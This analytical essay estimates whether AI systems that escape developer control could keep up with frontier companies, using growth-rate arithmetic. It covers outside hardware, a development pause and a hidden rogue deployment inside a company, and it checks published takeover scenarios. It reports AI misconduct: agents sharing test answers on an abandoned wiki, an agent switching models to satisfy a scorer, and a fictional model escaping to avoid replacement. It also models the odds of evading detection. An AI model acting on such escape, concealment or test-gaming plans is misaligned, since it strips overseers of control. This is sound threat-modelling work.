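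Kwa's simplified version of the project's model, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight parameters and gives a later forecast, with AI doing 99 per cent of AI research and development around 2032. Kwa made the forecast before the fall in OpenAI's loss and before most of the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's work, which explains part of the five-year difference. The milestones also differ, and AI could replace the best researchers some time before companies had handed over nearly all the work. An estimate that covers 2027 to 2032 should allow for both forecasts, because they imply very different frontiers in the middle of that period.

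### Unreleased models and open weights

Public scores lag behind the frontier because companies test and use models internally before releasing them. dprkay used METR's index to estimate this lag at Anthropic. Two unnamed models differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. This probably understates the full lag. dprkay takes the unnamed and public models to be different versions of the same pretrained models, so the comparison leaves out any newer model that had no public counterpart yet.

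A constant lag between building models and releasing them doesn't affect the measured speed. But if companies hold models back for longer as safety requirements tighten, public scores will rise more slowly than the frontier, and an outside observer will underestimate how fast an escaped system has to improve.

An escaped system can switch to an open-weight model, so the lag of those models limits how far it can fall behind the frontier. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. That puts it between two versions of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI released in March, so it lags the frontier by a little over four months. The 90 per cent range for its score corresponds to lags of roughly three to seven months.

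The best open-weight models are probably falling further behind the frontier. Ivanov calculates that they gain 13.3 points a year while the frontier gains 16.6, which adds 2.4 months to their lag every year. An escaped system that kept switching to the newest open-weight model would fall behind at the same rate, so it would have to add improvements of its own to keep the gap from growing, and larger ones to catch up.

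### Three rates for the comparison

The estimates of software progress support a range of rates for the frontier. The table gives three, rounded for ease of use.

| Rate | Doublings of software efficiency per year | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 times | 8 times |
| Middle | 2 | 4 times | 64 times |
| High | 4 | 16 times | About 4,100 times |

The low rate is slightly above Patel and Han's result. It would also apply if an agreement among companies halved the middle rate. The middle rate matches Forethought's estimate and is a little above that of *The Price of Progress*. This seems right because both estimates predate most of the help that companies now get from AI. The high rate applies if this help has doubled the pace, in line with Kwa's estimate for individual researchers. The loss record would also imply the high rate with a floor of 0.5, but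 that calculation uses invented numbers.

The fall in loss does not justify multiplying the middle rate by seven, because loss and software efficiency are different quantities and some of the fall came from additional hardware. Multiplying by seven would give 14 doublings a year, a 16,000-fold gain, which is far larger than anything in the benchmark indices.

All three rates leave out the companies' new chips, which add another one to two doublings of effective computing power a year. The rates also describe only the period before AI can do all of a company's research. For an estimator who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast, the high rate applies only until AI reaches that point. After that, the growth equation applies to the companies too, and Greenblatt's estimate implies about 16 doublings in the first year.

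## Comparing the escaped system with the frontier

In 2024, several AI safety researchers argued online about how much to worry about AIs that could earn enough money to run themselves and copy themselves to other machines. The most sceptical thought the worry overrated unless the AI was already superintelligent. A less capable AI, the sceptic argued, would live on the fringes of society and spend much of its effort avoiding people who wanted to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less hardware. The sceptic was more concerned about the millions of other models that people would be deploying on purpose, some of them to do AI research.

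One participant replied that escaped systems might be very hard to shut down, since governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgencies. But the participant agreed that, without a slowdown, it would be surprising if escaped systems could compete with companies that had many more chips.

Another participant worried about what would happen if the companies did slow down, because human staff make a company's project fairly easy to find and stop, and an escaped system has no staff. The sceptic answered that a world able to halt the companies could also restrict escaped systems, just as the United States and China could deal with North Korea's weapons once they had agreed to end their own arms race. The other participant thought this was about 60 per cent likely to be right and considered the remaining risk too large to ignore.

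A third objection was that a system with good hacking skills could steal the companies' progress instead of reproducing it. Few people in the debate thought that an escaped system would win a straight race against the companies, and they mostly disagreed about whether it would have to run one. The comparison therefore has to start with a straight race and then add the exceptions.

### The ratio of growth rates

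When AIs do all the research, the growth equation makes software efficiency improve at a rate proportional to *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, where *C* is the hardware available for research and *A* is software efficiency. Suppose an escaped system has just left with a company's best model and software. *A* is then the same on both sides and cancels out:

escaped system's growth rate / company's growth rate = (*C*<sub>escaped</sub> / *C*<sub>company</sub>)<sup>λ</sup>

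With a hundredth of the hardware and λ = 0.5, the escaped system improves a tenth as fast as the company. Its rate is more than a hundredth of the company's because the company suffers more from crowding, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the "stepping on toes effect". The table shows how many times slower the escaped system improves at first, for other amounts of hardware and values of λ.

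| Share of the company's research hardware | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 2.8 times slower | 5.5 | 15 |
| 1/100 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 1/1,000 | 8 | 32 | 250 |
| 1/4,400 | 12 | 66 | 820 |

The need for experiments doesn't change this ratio, as long as small experiments are informative. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort, which doubles when all the inputs double. A system with a hundredth of the hardware can run a hundredth of the AI researchers and a hundredth of the experiments, so it has a hundredth of the effort, no matter how well thinking can replace experiments. But if progress depends on experiments close to frontier size, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the escaped system will do worse than the table suggests, because it may not have enough hardware for even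 one experiment of that size.

The ratio compares how fast the two sides improve, and the gap between them depends on those speeds and on how much time passes. If returns to software research are 1, both speeds stay constant. If the company's software efficiency also doubles twice a year, it gains six doublings in three years, while a system improving a tenth as fast gains 0.6. That system's software is then about 42 times less efficient than the company's.

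Returns above 1 speed up the company too, so they don't help the escaped system catch up. If both start at the same level and follow the same equation, the escaped system can never overtake the company, because even if it drew level again, the company would still be improving faster with its additional hardware. If returns are below 1, the company slows down more than the escaped system because it has already found more of the easy improvements. The company's proportional lead eventually stops growing, but it doesn't disappear.

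Even a large lead in software wouldn't make up for having far fewer chips. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a system with a hundredth of the company's chips would need software a million times as efficient as the company's to improve at the same speed. With returns of 1 or less, no lead in software would let it match that speed.

The comparison so far leaves out what each side learns from the other's research. They share a good deal, and how much depends on the kind of escape.

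### Better methods also help the companies

AI is quickly getting cheaper to train, which helps large developers as well as the small ones that some people expect to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Over time, more people can afford a model of a given quality, which they call the access effect. Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. If a newly published method makes training three times as efficient, an escaped system with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 3,000, and a company with a million chips can do what used to take three million. The escaped system has improved a great deal but is no closer to the frontier, because the company has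 improved by the same factor.

The history of language models supports this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, the computing power used in training explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance on a broad benchmark. Methods that spread across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the computing power used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold. The data end before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, so the share explained by computing power may have fallen since.

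Methods like those Gundlach and colleagues studied, which help large training runs far more than small ones, widen the gap between the escaped system and the frontier even if everyone can use them.

Pilz and colleagues describe several exceptions, including performance ceilings. Once the best models do a task almost perfectly, they can't pull further ahead and everyone else catches up. Programs could already recognise more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so more hardware is of little use for that task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues similarly that low-budget "meek" models can catch up with the frontier in the long run if some progress is shared across the field, but says this could take much longer if leading companies keep their best methods secret. There is little sign yet of a ceiling on AI research ability, so performance ceilings matter more for narrow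 skills than for overtaking in general.

A small model can already beat a much larger one at a narrow skill. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model with 27 billion weights whose development an AI agent led. On RTLLM, a test of writing code for chip designs, the model beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. People supplied the initial expertise as working code, and the agent made the decisions after that. An escaped system could plausibly take the lead in some narrow field the same way, without being ahead overall.

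### Safety checks and private discoveries

An escaped system doesn't have to wait for safety tests or approvals. Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers could lose some of their lead if they put safety ahead of new capabilities. By the growth-rate ratio, if safety work halved a company's rate of improvement, a system with a hundredth of its hardware would improve a fifth as fast as the company, up from a tenth. Safety work would have to slow the company by 90 per cent before the two improved equally fast.

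A discovery that the companies lack could help more, because the assumption that both sides have the same software would no longer hold. A method that made training ten times as efficient would be worth about 20 months of software progress at the middle rate for the frontier, two doublings a year. However, a system with a hundredth of a company's hardware could still do only a tenth as much effective training.

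Gains of that size exist. Mertens and colleagues find that small developers would have needed 60 times the computing power to match the training runs of the most efficient major developer. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The largest differences between developers were among smaller models, so they may not carry over to the frontier, and some may come from better data or help from a larger model rather than secret methods. A 60-fold advantage would also fall well short of making up for a thousandfold difference in hardware.

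The companies are also more likely to make any particular discovery first. Suppose each side's chance of making it in a given week is proportional to its speed of progress. An escaped system that improves a tenth as fast as one company would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating that company to the discovery, and a 1 in 51 chance of beating five such companies. The system could get lucky or search where nobody else is looking, but we shouldn't assume either without evidence.

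### The fast-follower argument

*Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes one way a leading company could lose its advantage. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a rival with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the research behind the two earlier steps.

People who replied to Whitfill suggested that a company could keep its best models for itself, sell less capable ones, or limit how much work outsiders can get from them. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it. Another reply was that someone would probably steal the weights, in which case none of these limits would help.

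The argument is strong for a rival company with plenty of hardware, but an escaped system with 1,000 chips would need more than nine years for a single frontier-sized training run. It could obtain GPT-8, but it couldn't use GPT-8's abilities to produce GPT-9 in time to matter. Copying therefore lets it match the frontier but not pass it. If it obtained the newest frontier model every six months, it would be level on that day and six months behind just before the next one, or three months behind on average. With a hundredth of a company's research hardware and λ = 0.5, its own research would recover about 18 days of that six-month gap.

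Agents have at least shown that they will switch models to complete a task. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use GPT-3.5 to solve a problem, but the GPT-3.5 account had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the answers, searched online for a free model and used that instead. This is far from acquiring a frontier model's weights, but it suggests that loyalty to its own model wouldn't stop a system from switching.

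### Outside hardware while the companies continue

The first case is a system with 1,000 rented chips and the weights of a company's best model. If it pays its own rent and loses no machines, it can use 200 chips for research, about 1/4,400 of what OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025. If a backer pays the rent, it can use all 1,000, about 1/870 of what OpenAI had. These fractions overstate the system's share, because the companies' hardware has grown since then.

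Measuring the system's research in days of company progress gives a result that doesn't depend on how fast the frontier is moving. With 200 research chips and λ = 0.5, the system improves 66 times more slowly than the company, so two years of its research are worth about 11 days of the company's. With 1,000 research chips and the same λ, two years are worth 25 days. Across the full range of cases, two years are worth between about one day (200 chips and λ = 0.8) and a little over three months (1,000 chips and λ = 0.3).

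If the system relied only on the weights it left with and its own discoveries, it would therefore be 21 to 24 months behind the frontier after two years. It can do much better by switching to the newest open-weight model. Those models were a little over four months behind the frontier in mid-2026, and the gap was growing by about 2.4 months a year, which would put the system about nine months behind after two years. The range is about 5 to 12 months, allowing for uncertainty in that gap and for the system's own research.

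Even this is somewhat generous, because some of the frontier's progress comes from new chips, and a month of software research can't replace a month of progress in both software and chips. The system might also lose some of its own improvements each time it switches models, because a fine-tuned skill belongs to one set of weights. It could still reuse the method and the training examples.

The system seems to have well below a 1 per cent chance of overtaking the frontier within two years, either in its best single model or in total research output. It is much more likely to lead in one narrow skill. The chance of that is perhaps a few per cent for a skill that the companies also care about, and higher for one that they neglect.

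### Outside hardware during a pause

A pause in frontier development would change the comparison more than anything the escaped system could do on 1,000 chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two authors at Anthropic want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause that development.

Suppose all the companies stop and the system has a thousandth of one company's research hardware, roughly the 1,000 chips it had in the earlier case with a backer. How soon it could overtake them depends on whether it trains a new model or improves the one it has.

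Training a new model from scratch is the slow way. To match a frontier model in the same training time on a thousandth of the hardware, the system needs software about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes ten doublings of efficiency (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024), or two and a half years at one doubling a quarter. The resulting model only equals the ones the companies had when they stopped.

One doubling a quarter is also the high rate for the frontier, with all the companies' hardware and staff. The system's own research would be about 32 times slower if λ is 0.5, so each doubling would take eight years and all ten would take about 80. It could go faster only if others continued to publish better methods. Estimates of progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of the range:

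| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 17 years |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 7.6 years |
| 3 times | Pretraining in general | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 3 years |

The first row probably fits a small operator best. The system could save three doublings by training for two years instead of three months. Even so, a pause of a year or two wouldn't give it time to train a frontier-sized model from scratch.

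Improving existing weights is much faster because a system that has the companies' best model starts level with the frontier, so any real improvement puts it ahead. With a thousandth of a company's hardware, the system would make about as much progress in a year as the company normally makes in 12 days if λ is 0.5. That figure falls to about a day and a half if λ is 0.8 and rises to about six and a half weeks if λ is 0.3. The system could therefore overtake the frontier during the first year, but only by a small margin, and a company could still run about a thousand times as many copies.

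The result changes greatly if the system starts slightly behind. If it left with a model two months behind the companies' best unreleased one, it would take more than five years to catch up at 12 days of progress a year, or about 16 months with λ at 0.3. Most escaped systems would start with some lag like this, because the newest model is usually still inside the company when the pause begins.

If every company stopped all capability research for a year, an escaped system that started level with the frontier would have perhaps a 60 per cent chance of producing a single model better than any of theirs. The main reason for doubt is that fine-tuning can make a model worse without the system detecting it. If the system started two months behind, the chance would be closer to 10 per cent. Both figures assume that it survives, tries to improve itself and keeps its hardware.

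The sceptic's reply from 2024 bears on the last assumption. A pause enforced by governments would involve tracking large numbers of chips, which would make it harder for the system to keep 1,000 of them. If it lost nine tenths of them, its research would slow by a factor of about three, and a year of its work would be worth less than four days of work at the frontier. A voluntary pause among companies would not offer this protection, because it would not affect anyone else's hardware.

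If companies pause only their largest training runs, they can still improve harnesses and fine-tune their existing models. The escaped system would be making the same kinds of improvements with far less hardware, so a system that started level with the companies' best models would fall behind even during the pause.

### A rogue deployment that draws in each new model

In the third case, a group of agents inside a company secretly uses 3 per cent of the company's research hardware and adopts every new model the company finishes. That share is deliberately generous. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would have been about 26,000 chips, ten times the number of hidden chips that already looked high for a single data centre.

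With λ = 0.5, the group's own research is about 17 per cent as fast as the company's. If the company finishes a new model every six weeks, the group makes about as much progress in that time as the company makes in one week. This falls to three days of company progress if λ = 0.8 and rises to two weeks if λ = 0.3.

In the other two cases, the system has to make up for discoveries it can't see. Here, the group can read the company's research and add its own, while the company doesn't learn what the group finds. So the argument that the side with less hardware can never overtake the other doesn't apply. If the group needs two weeks to adopt each new model, it is behind for two weeks out of every six. For the other four, it has the company's best model plus its own improvements, so it is slightly ahead.

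A lead of a few days is unimportant in itself. With 3 per cent of the hardware, the group can't train a frontier model as quickly as the company can, so it depends on the company to keep producing better ones. It matters more that the group stays at the frontier for as long as it can keep recruiting, while a system on outside hardware falls further behind every month.

The group's main problem is survival. If the company has a 50 per cent chance of finding the group each week, the group has a 1 in 64 chance of lasting the six weeks until the next model. If the weekly chance is 10 per cent, the group has about a 50 per cent chance of lasting six weeks but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a year. At 2 per cent a week, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting the year.

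Each new model also has to agree to join. Some of the July agents refused to take part in what most of the others were doing, and a newer model might report the group. If each model has an 80 per cent chance of joining, and one refusal ends the deployment, the chance of recruiting eight models in a row is 17 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of discovery each week, the chance of lasting a year and recruiting all eight is about 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent weekly chance of discovery, it is below 0.1 per cent.

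These figures aren't independent in practice. A more capable group may be better at staying hidden, and models trained in similar ways may all join or all refuse. If the group influenced the next model's training, the chance of that model joining could rise towards certainty. The early weeks would then be the best time to stop the group, and a calculation that assumes constant risks would be too optimistic about the later weeks.

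### Which input changes the answer most

Better estimates of hardware would change all three cases less than one might expect, because with λ = 0.5, ten times as many chips make research only about three times as fast. In the first case, with 2,000 research chips instead of 200, two years of work would match about 35 days of company progress rather than 11, which is still far less than the lag. In the third case, cutting the hidden share from 3 per cent to 1/350 reduces the group's research between models from a week to about two days, but the group keeps the company's newest model either way.

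| Case | Most important input | Less favourable to the system | More favourable to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, companies continuing | Access to newer models | No newer models: 21 to 24 months behind after two years | Newest open-weight models: 5 to 12 months behind |
| Outside, companies paused | Lag when the pause begins | Two months: more than five years to draw level | None: ahead after its first real improvement |
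| Inside, adopting each new model | Weekly chance of discovery | 50 per cent: 1 in 64 lasts until the next model | 2 per cent: about 9 in 10 last until the next model |

In the first case, more chips would not reverse the answer unless the system became one of the world's largest developers. Regular access to the companies' unreleased models would reverse it, but a system with that access is closer to the third case, whatever hardware it runs on.

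In the second case, λ is the next most important quantity, because it determines whether a year of work on a thousandth of the hardware is worth a day and a half or over six weeks. Researchers have little direct evidence about λ for AI research. Assigning computing budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill suggested, could help measure it if the budgets covered running the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

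The returns to software research matter less than the attention they get suggests. They strongly affect how fast either side moves after the first few doublings, but the escaped system rarely gets that far. If the frontier completes two doublings a year and the escaped system is 66 times slower, its first doubling takes 33 years.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to assume the frontier stands still. Suppose an escaped system doubles its software efficiency every year. After two years it is four times as efficient as when it escaped, and well ahead of the model its developer had then. But if the companies have been doubling their software efficiency twice a year, they have gained 16-fold, and the system is only a quarter as efficient as theirs. A less obvious version is to compare the system with the best public model, when the companies have better ones they haven't released.

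Treating more copies as greater capability is also a mistake. If a problem is too hard for every copy of a model, running twice as many copies probably won't solve it. Copies do count when comparing total research output, as long as the comparison includes the company's copies as well as the escaped system's.

Capability also falls more slowly than computing power, so a hardware ratio overstates the gap in capability. In the data that Mertens and colleagues analysed, ten times the computing power multiplied a model's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly by about 2.2. By that relationship, if a frontier model scores 80 per cent, a model trained with a thousandth of the computing power and equally good methods scores about 27. The gap would look much smaller on an easier test, where the frontier model scores 99 per cent and the other about 90. Someone who looked only at that test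 might conclude that the two were nearly level.

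## Checking published scenarios against the estimate

Several writers have described in detail how an escaped AI might improve itself. Readers can check whether the stated premises of each scenario would produce the speed it describes, though the scenarios are stories and aren't evidence that anything will happen. The four premises that matter most are where the system runs, how much computing power it has, how it improves itself, and what developers do in the meantime. Changing one premise at a time shows which ones the speed depends on.

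The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) branches off from it in mid-2026 and gives the most detailed account of escaped systems. The table compares Ånestrand's scenario with Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay about AI and government.

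| Scenario | Where the system runs | Computing power | How it improves | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ånestrand, 2026 | Outside hardware | Enough for 100,000 instances by November | Fine-tuning and better harnesses | Keep building, and help to shut down the worst escaped systems |
| Ånestrand, October 2027 onwards | Outside hardware, after escaping from OpenBrain | Grows rapidly | Builds a successor | Switch to a safer model, then join an international project |
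| Clymer | Mainly inside its company | The company's own | The company's automated research | Keep building it |
| Gwern | Hijacked consumer devices | A billion devices | Pretrains a much larger successor | Notice within days, but too late |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Infected computers | Whatever those computers provide | No self-improvement described | Keep building, while platforms and governments restrict access |

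### The pace of AI 2027

The Rogue Replication Timeline takes its models and most of its dates from *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, and its algorithms improve 50 times as fast as they would without AI, which is about a year of ordinary progress every week.

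The number of copies multiplied by their speed grows only 2.5-fold in those six months, while the pace grows 12.5-fold. Most of the difference has to come from better work by each copy, especially better decisions about which experiments to run. The scenario does include the computing power needed for experiments, which in June is about four times what the AI researchers themselves use. Someone who doubts that models will develop good research judgement so quickly should therefore expect a slower pace, even with the same number of chips.

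*AI 2027* also contains a rough test of how much stolen weights help. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, steals Agent-2 in February. By August it has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and progresses half as fast, mainly because it lacks chips. With λ at 0.5, half the hardware would give 71 per cent of the pace. Half the pace implies a λ of about 1, although DeepCent's older models probably explain part of the shortfall. With λ at 1, an escaped system with a hundredth of OpenBrain's research hardware would improve only a hundredth as fast, so the assumptions behind *AI 2027* imply slower progress for small operators than the middle values used in the worked cases.

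The dates are much less certain than a month-by-month story suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so those 12 months could take from ten weeks to five years. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, three of the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. In the second shift, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

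In February 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, events the scenario sets in October 2027 would happen in about February 2029. But in its November update the project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so the February correction is out of date. Any correction to the dates in *AI 2027* also applies to a scenario that branches off from it, even if that scenario's author has never revised it.

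### A million escaped copies

In Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline, the first wave of escaped systems begins in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with instructions and money. About 100,000 instances are running by November. Of these, 70 per cent earn money, 20 per cent work on cyber operations for governments, 7 per cent pursue miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent pursue destructive ones. Money-making systems dominate because people give them starting funds and they devote all their resources to growth.

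In February 2027, governments deploy Agent-2 for cyber operations, and its weights leak within a month. Most existing systems switch to it, and the population reaches about a million by April and 1.7 million by mid-2027. In a reply to a reader, Ånestrand explains that Agent-2 is too large for the population to exceed a few million.

The earlier hardware assumptions give similar limits. *AI 2027* puts Agent-2's weights at about 2.5 terabytes, which is 1.25 trillion weights at two bytes each. If each instance does the work of one person, a million instances would need about 560,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost nearly $15 billion a year to rent. Three million instances would need almost 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

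Growing from 100,000 instances to a million in five months means doubling every six and a half weeks. In the earlier example, where adding a machine costs four weeks' rent in advance, the systems would have to earn 45 per cent more than their rent to grow that fast, even if nobody shut any of them down. If hosts shut down 5 per cent of the machines each week, the systems would have to earn almost 70 per cent more than their rent. Margins that high seem unlikely for copies competing with one another for the same online work. The growth is more plausible if governments and other backers pay for much of the hardware, as they do in the story.

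The million instances also don't all work on one research project. None of Ånestrand's four groups has self-improvement as its main aim, although some systems join online communities that work on it. If 1 per cent of the million cooperated on AI research, they would have 5,600 chips. OpenAI would have about 600 times as much computing power for research and training, assuming its total grew fourfold in 2026 and half goes to those uses. With λ at 0.5, the group would improve about 25 times more slowly than OpenAI. In Ånestrand's scenario, these systems also stay well behind the companies and are limited to fine-tuning and better harnesses, partly because they lack computing power.

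### Agent-4 and its successor

The pace changes in October 2027, when Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer AI. It escapes, spreads rapidly and begins to build Agent-5. By early 2028, Agent-5 is strong enough to negotiate with the United States and China.

This is close to the most favourable case for an escaped system. Agent-4 leaves with the best weights in the world, and one copy is already better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain is also giving up the model that made its research so fast. If OpenBrain had kept using Agent-4, an escaped copy with a hundredth of the company's research hardware would have improved a tenth as fast, assuming λ is 0.5. The copy would still have made a year of ordinary progress every ten weeks, but it would have kept falling further behind OpenBrain.

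In the faster ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs about three months to go from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person. If Agent-5 is a step of similar size, Agent-4 would take 30 months to build it with a hundredth of OpenBrain's research hardware. To finish in six months, it would need a quarter of OpenBrain's hardware.

OpenBrain has about 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. In June it was using 31 per cent of its computing power for experiments and AI researchers. A quarter of that is about 1.5 per cent of the world total. The scenario's power figures suggest roughly 46 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, so Agent-4 would need at least 700,000, about three quarters of what all the other escaped systems held in mid-2027.

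Another reason Ånestrand expected only a short delay is that Agent-4 would probably have made some progress on its successor before it left. Agent-5 is also much smaller than Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which makes it easier to run on scattered hardware, though not necessarily easier to develop. If Agent-4 had already done 80 per cent of the work on Agent-5 inside OpenBrain, it could finish the rest in six months with a hundredth of the company's research hardware. The short delay therefore depends either on a very large amount of outside hardware or on work that Agent-4 did at OpenBrain before it left.

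Even so, Agent-5 doesn't win. The United States and China jointly build an aligned superintelligence with more resources than Agent-5, and introduce secure hardware to cut escaped systems off from computing power. Agent-5 settles for territory in space. A system can therefore be dangerous enough to bargain with governments without staying ahead of the frontier, so a forecast that an escaped AI will become that dangerous shouldn't count as a forecast that it will stay ahead.

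### The predictions for 2026

Part of Ånestrand's scenario can already be checked against events. Its first wave begins in mid-2026, and the attack on Hugging Face took place that July. But in the scenario, the systems come from a public release of weights, whereas the July agents were running on OpenAI's own hardware.

The predicted population is much further from what is known. METR counted only about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and in a September essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball still placed the first self-sustaining AIs in the future. A capable open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July. The absence of a visible wave since then counts somewhat against the idea that such a release is enough to start one, but it is weak evidence against a small number of well-hidden copies.

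Ånestrand was more accurate about how the systems would interact. In the scenario, escaped AIs gather in online communities. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Reuters report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Volunteers then found more such sites. However, the agents on the wiki were trading answers to a timed test, not working on self-improvement as the communities in the scenario do.

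In the scenario, experts also reassure the public that the companies' best models only marginally speed up research. That claim was already doubtful by August 2026, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development. The experts' other claim, that escaped systems lack computing power, has held up better.

### Improvement at the company's expense

In Clymer's story, a model called U3 automates most of the research at its own company while hiding its goals. Some copies escape unnoticed and work with the copies still inside, where most of the improvement takes place. U3 improves at the speed of the frontier because it is the frontier model. The company pays for the chips, so the escaped copies don't need to find a large amount of hardware.

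The speed depends on the developer continuing its work. People at the company worry about U3's goals and about reasoning they can't interpret, but largely ignore these concerns because of commercial and international competition. The weekly risk to U3 is therefore the chance that someone finds strong evidence against it and the company acts on that evidence. U3 has to avoid this for about a year, so even a 2 per cent weekly risk would probably stop it.

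The evidence for that premise is mixed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises from 2025 in which monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that companies don't always give in to competition. At least one of Clymer's dates was too early. In that scenario, U3 writes almost all its company's code by October 2025, a level that Anthropic reported for Claude about a year later.

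### A billion devices and one discovery

Gwern tells a much faster story. A model called Clippy escapes during a training run, rents hardware, and then takes over about a billion consumer devices. Within a week it has pretrained a successor that matches the best human minds at almost everything, and within a month it has defeated humanity.

The story's hardware arithmetic follows from its premises. The original run used 4,096 chips for a day, each as powerful as at least eight ordinary devices. Half a billion devices working for a week could do about 100,000 times as much computation, or about 1,000 times as much as the largest AI runs in the story. But that total assumes that the devices lose almost no computing time to slow connections. Clippy gives up on training a new model while it has only rented machines, because their connections are too poor. Later, it needs several hours to exchange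 each round of updates. In reality, Pluralis trained its model on only about 1,700 graphics cards.

Gwern acknowledges that even a billion devices wouldn't normally be enough, because training would take so long that people would shut the network down first. Clippy solves this by discovering a method that cuts training time from decades to days. Cutting 20 years to a week is about a 1,000-fold gain, or ten doublings of software efficiency. At the middle rate for the frontier, the companies would need five years to make the gain that Clippy makes within days.

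The discovery matters more than the devices in Gwern's story, because without the discovery there would be no takeover within a month. With a 1,000-fold gain, even 1,000 rented chips could complete a frontier-sized training run in three and a half days instead of more than nine years. But in the story the method has its advantage at very large scale, so a small operator might gain much less.

The story also depends on the best human-built models barely improving in the meantime. One reader asked why slightly weaker models of the same period hadn't already taken over. The only comparable rival in the story is a large government model that has to wait while people audit its reasoning, and Clippy destroys it. If several companies had models close to Clippy's level, one of them might have made the same discovery first.

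### Limits that apply to everyone

In *AI and Leviathan*, several weak AI agents leak onto the internet between 2024 and 2027 and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. Platforms restrict access and governments rush to nationalise computing infrastructure, but the agents aren't capable enough to threaten the world. AI that matches people at most tasks arrives around 2029. It doesn't set off an intelligence explosion, because shortages of data and computing power limit what larger models can learn.

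The essay applies those limits to AI development in general. Ånestrand infers that they would also stop escaped systems from improving quickly. That seems right, but escaped systems might still catch up. If larger models gained almost nothing from additional hardware, small operators would be at less of a disadvantage. An escaped system stays behind only if the limits slow it more than they slow the companies. The essay gives some reason to expect this, since the gap between open and proprietary models widens. Later, however, computing requirements fall and powerful agents spread more widely.

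The same foundation discussed the worm again in *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, reporting that building institutions to respond to such incidents took about 15 years. A slow response would help escaped systems survive, but it wouldn't by itself give them the hardware to improve.

### Questions for any forecast

- Where does the system run, and who pays for the hardware?
- What fraction of the leading developer's research hardware does it have on the same date?
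- Which improvements does it make, and could it test them on that hardware?
- How many doublings of software efficiency does the forecast require, and how long would the companies need for the same number?
- How far behind the best unreleased model does the system start, and what do the developers do while it catches up?
- Which premise would change the result most if it were wrong by a factor of ten, and what evidence supports it?
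- Which of the forecast's dates have already passed, and what happened?
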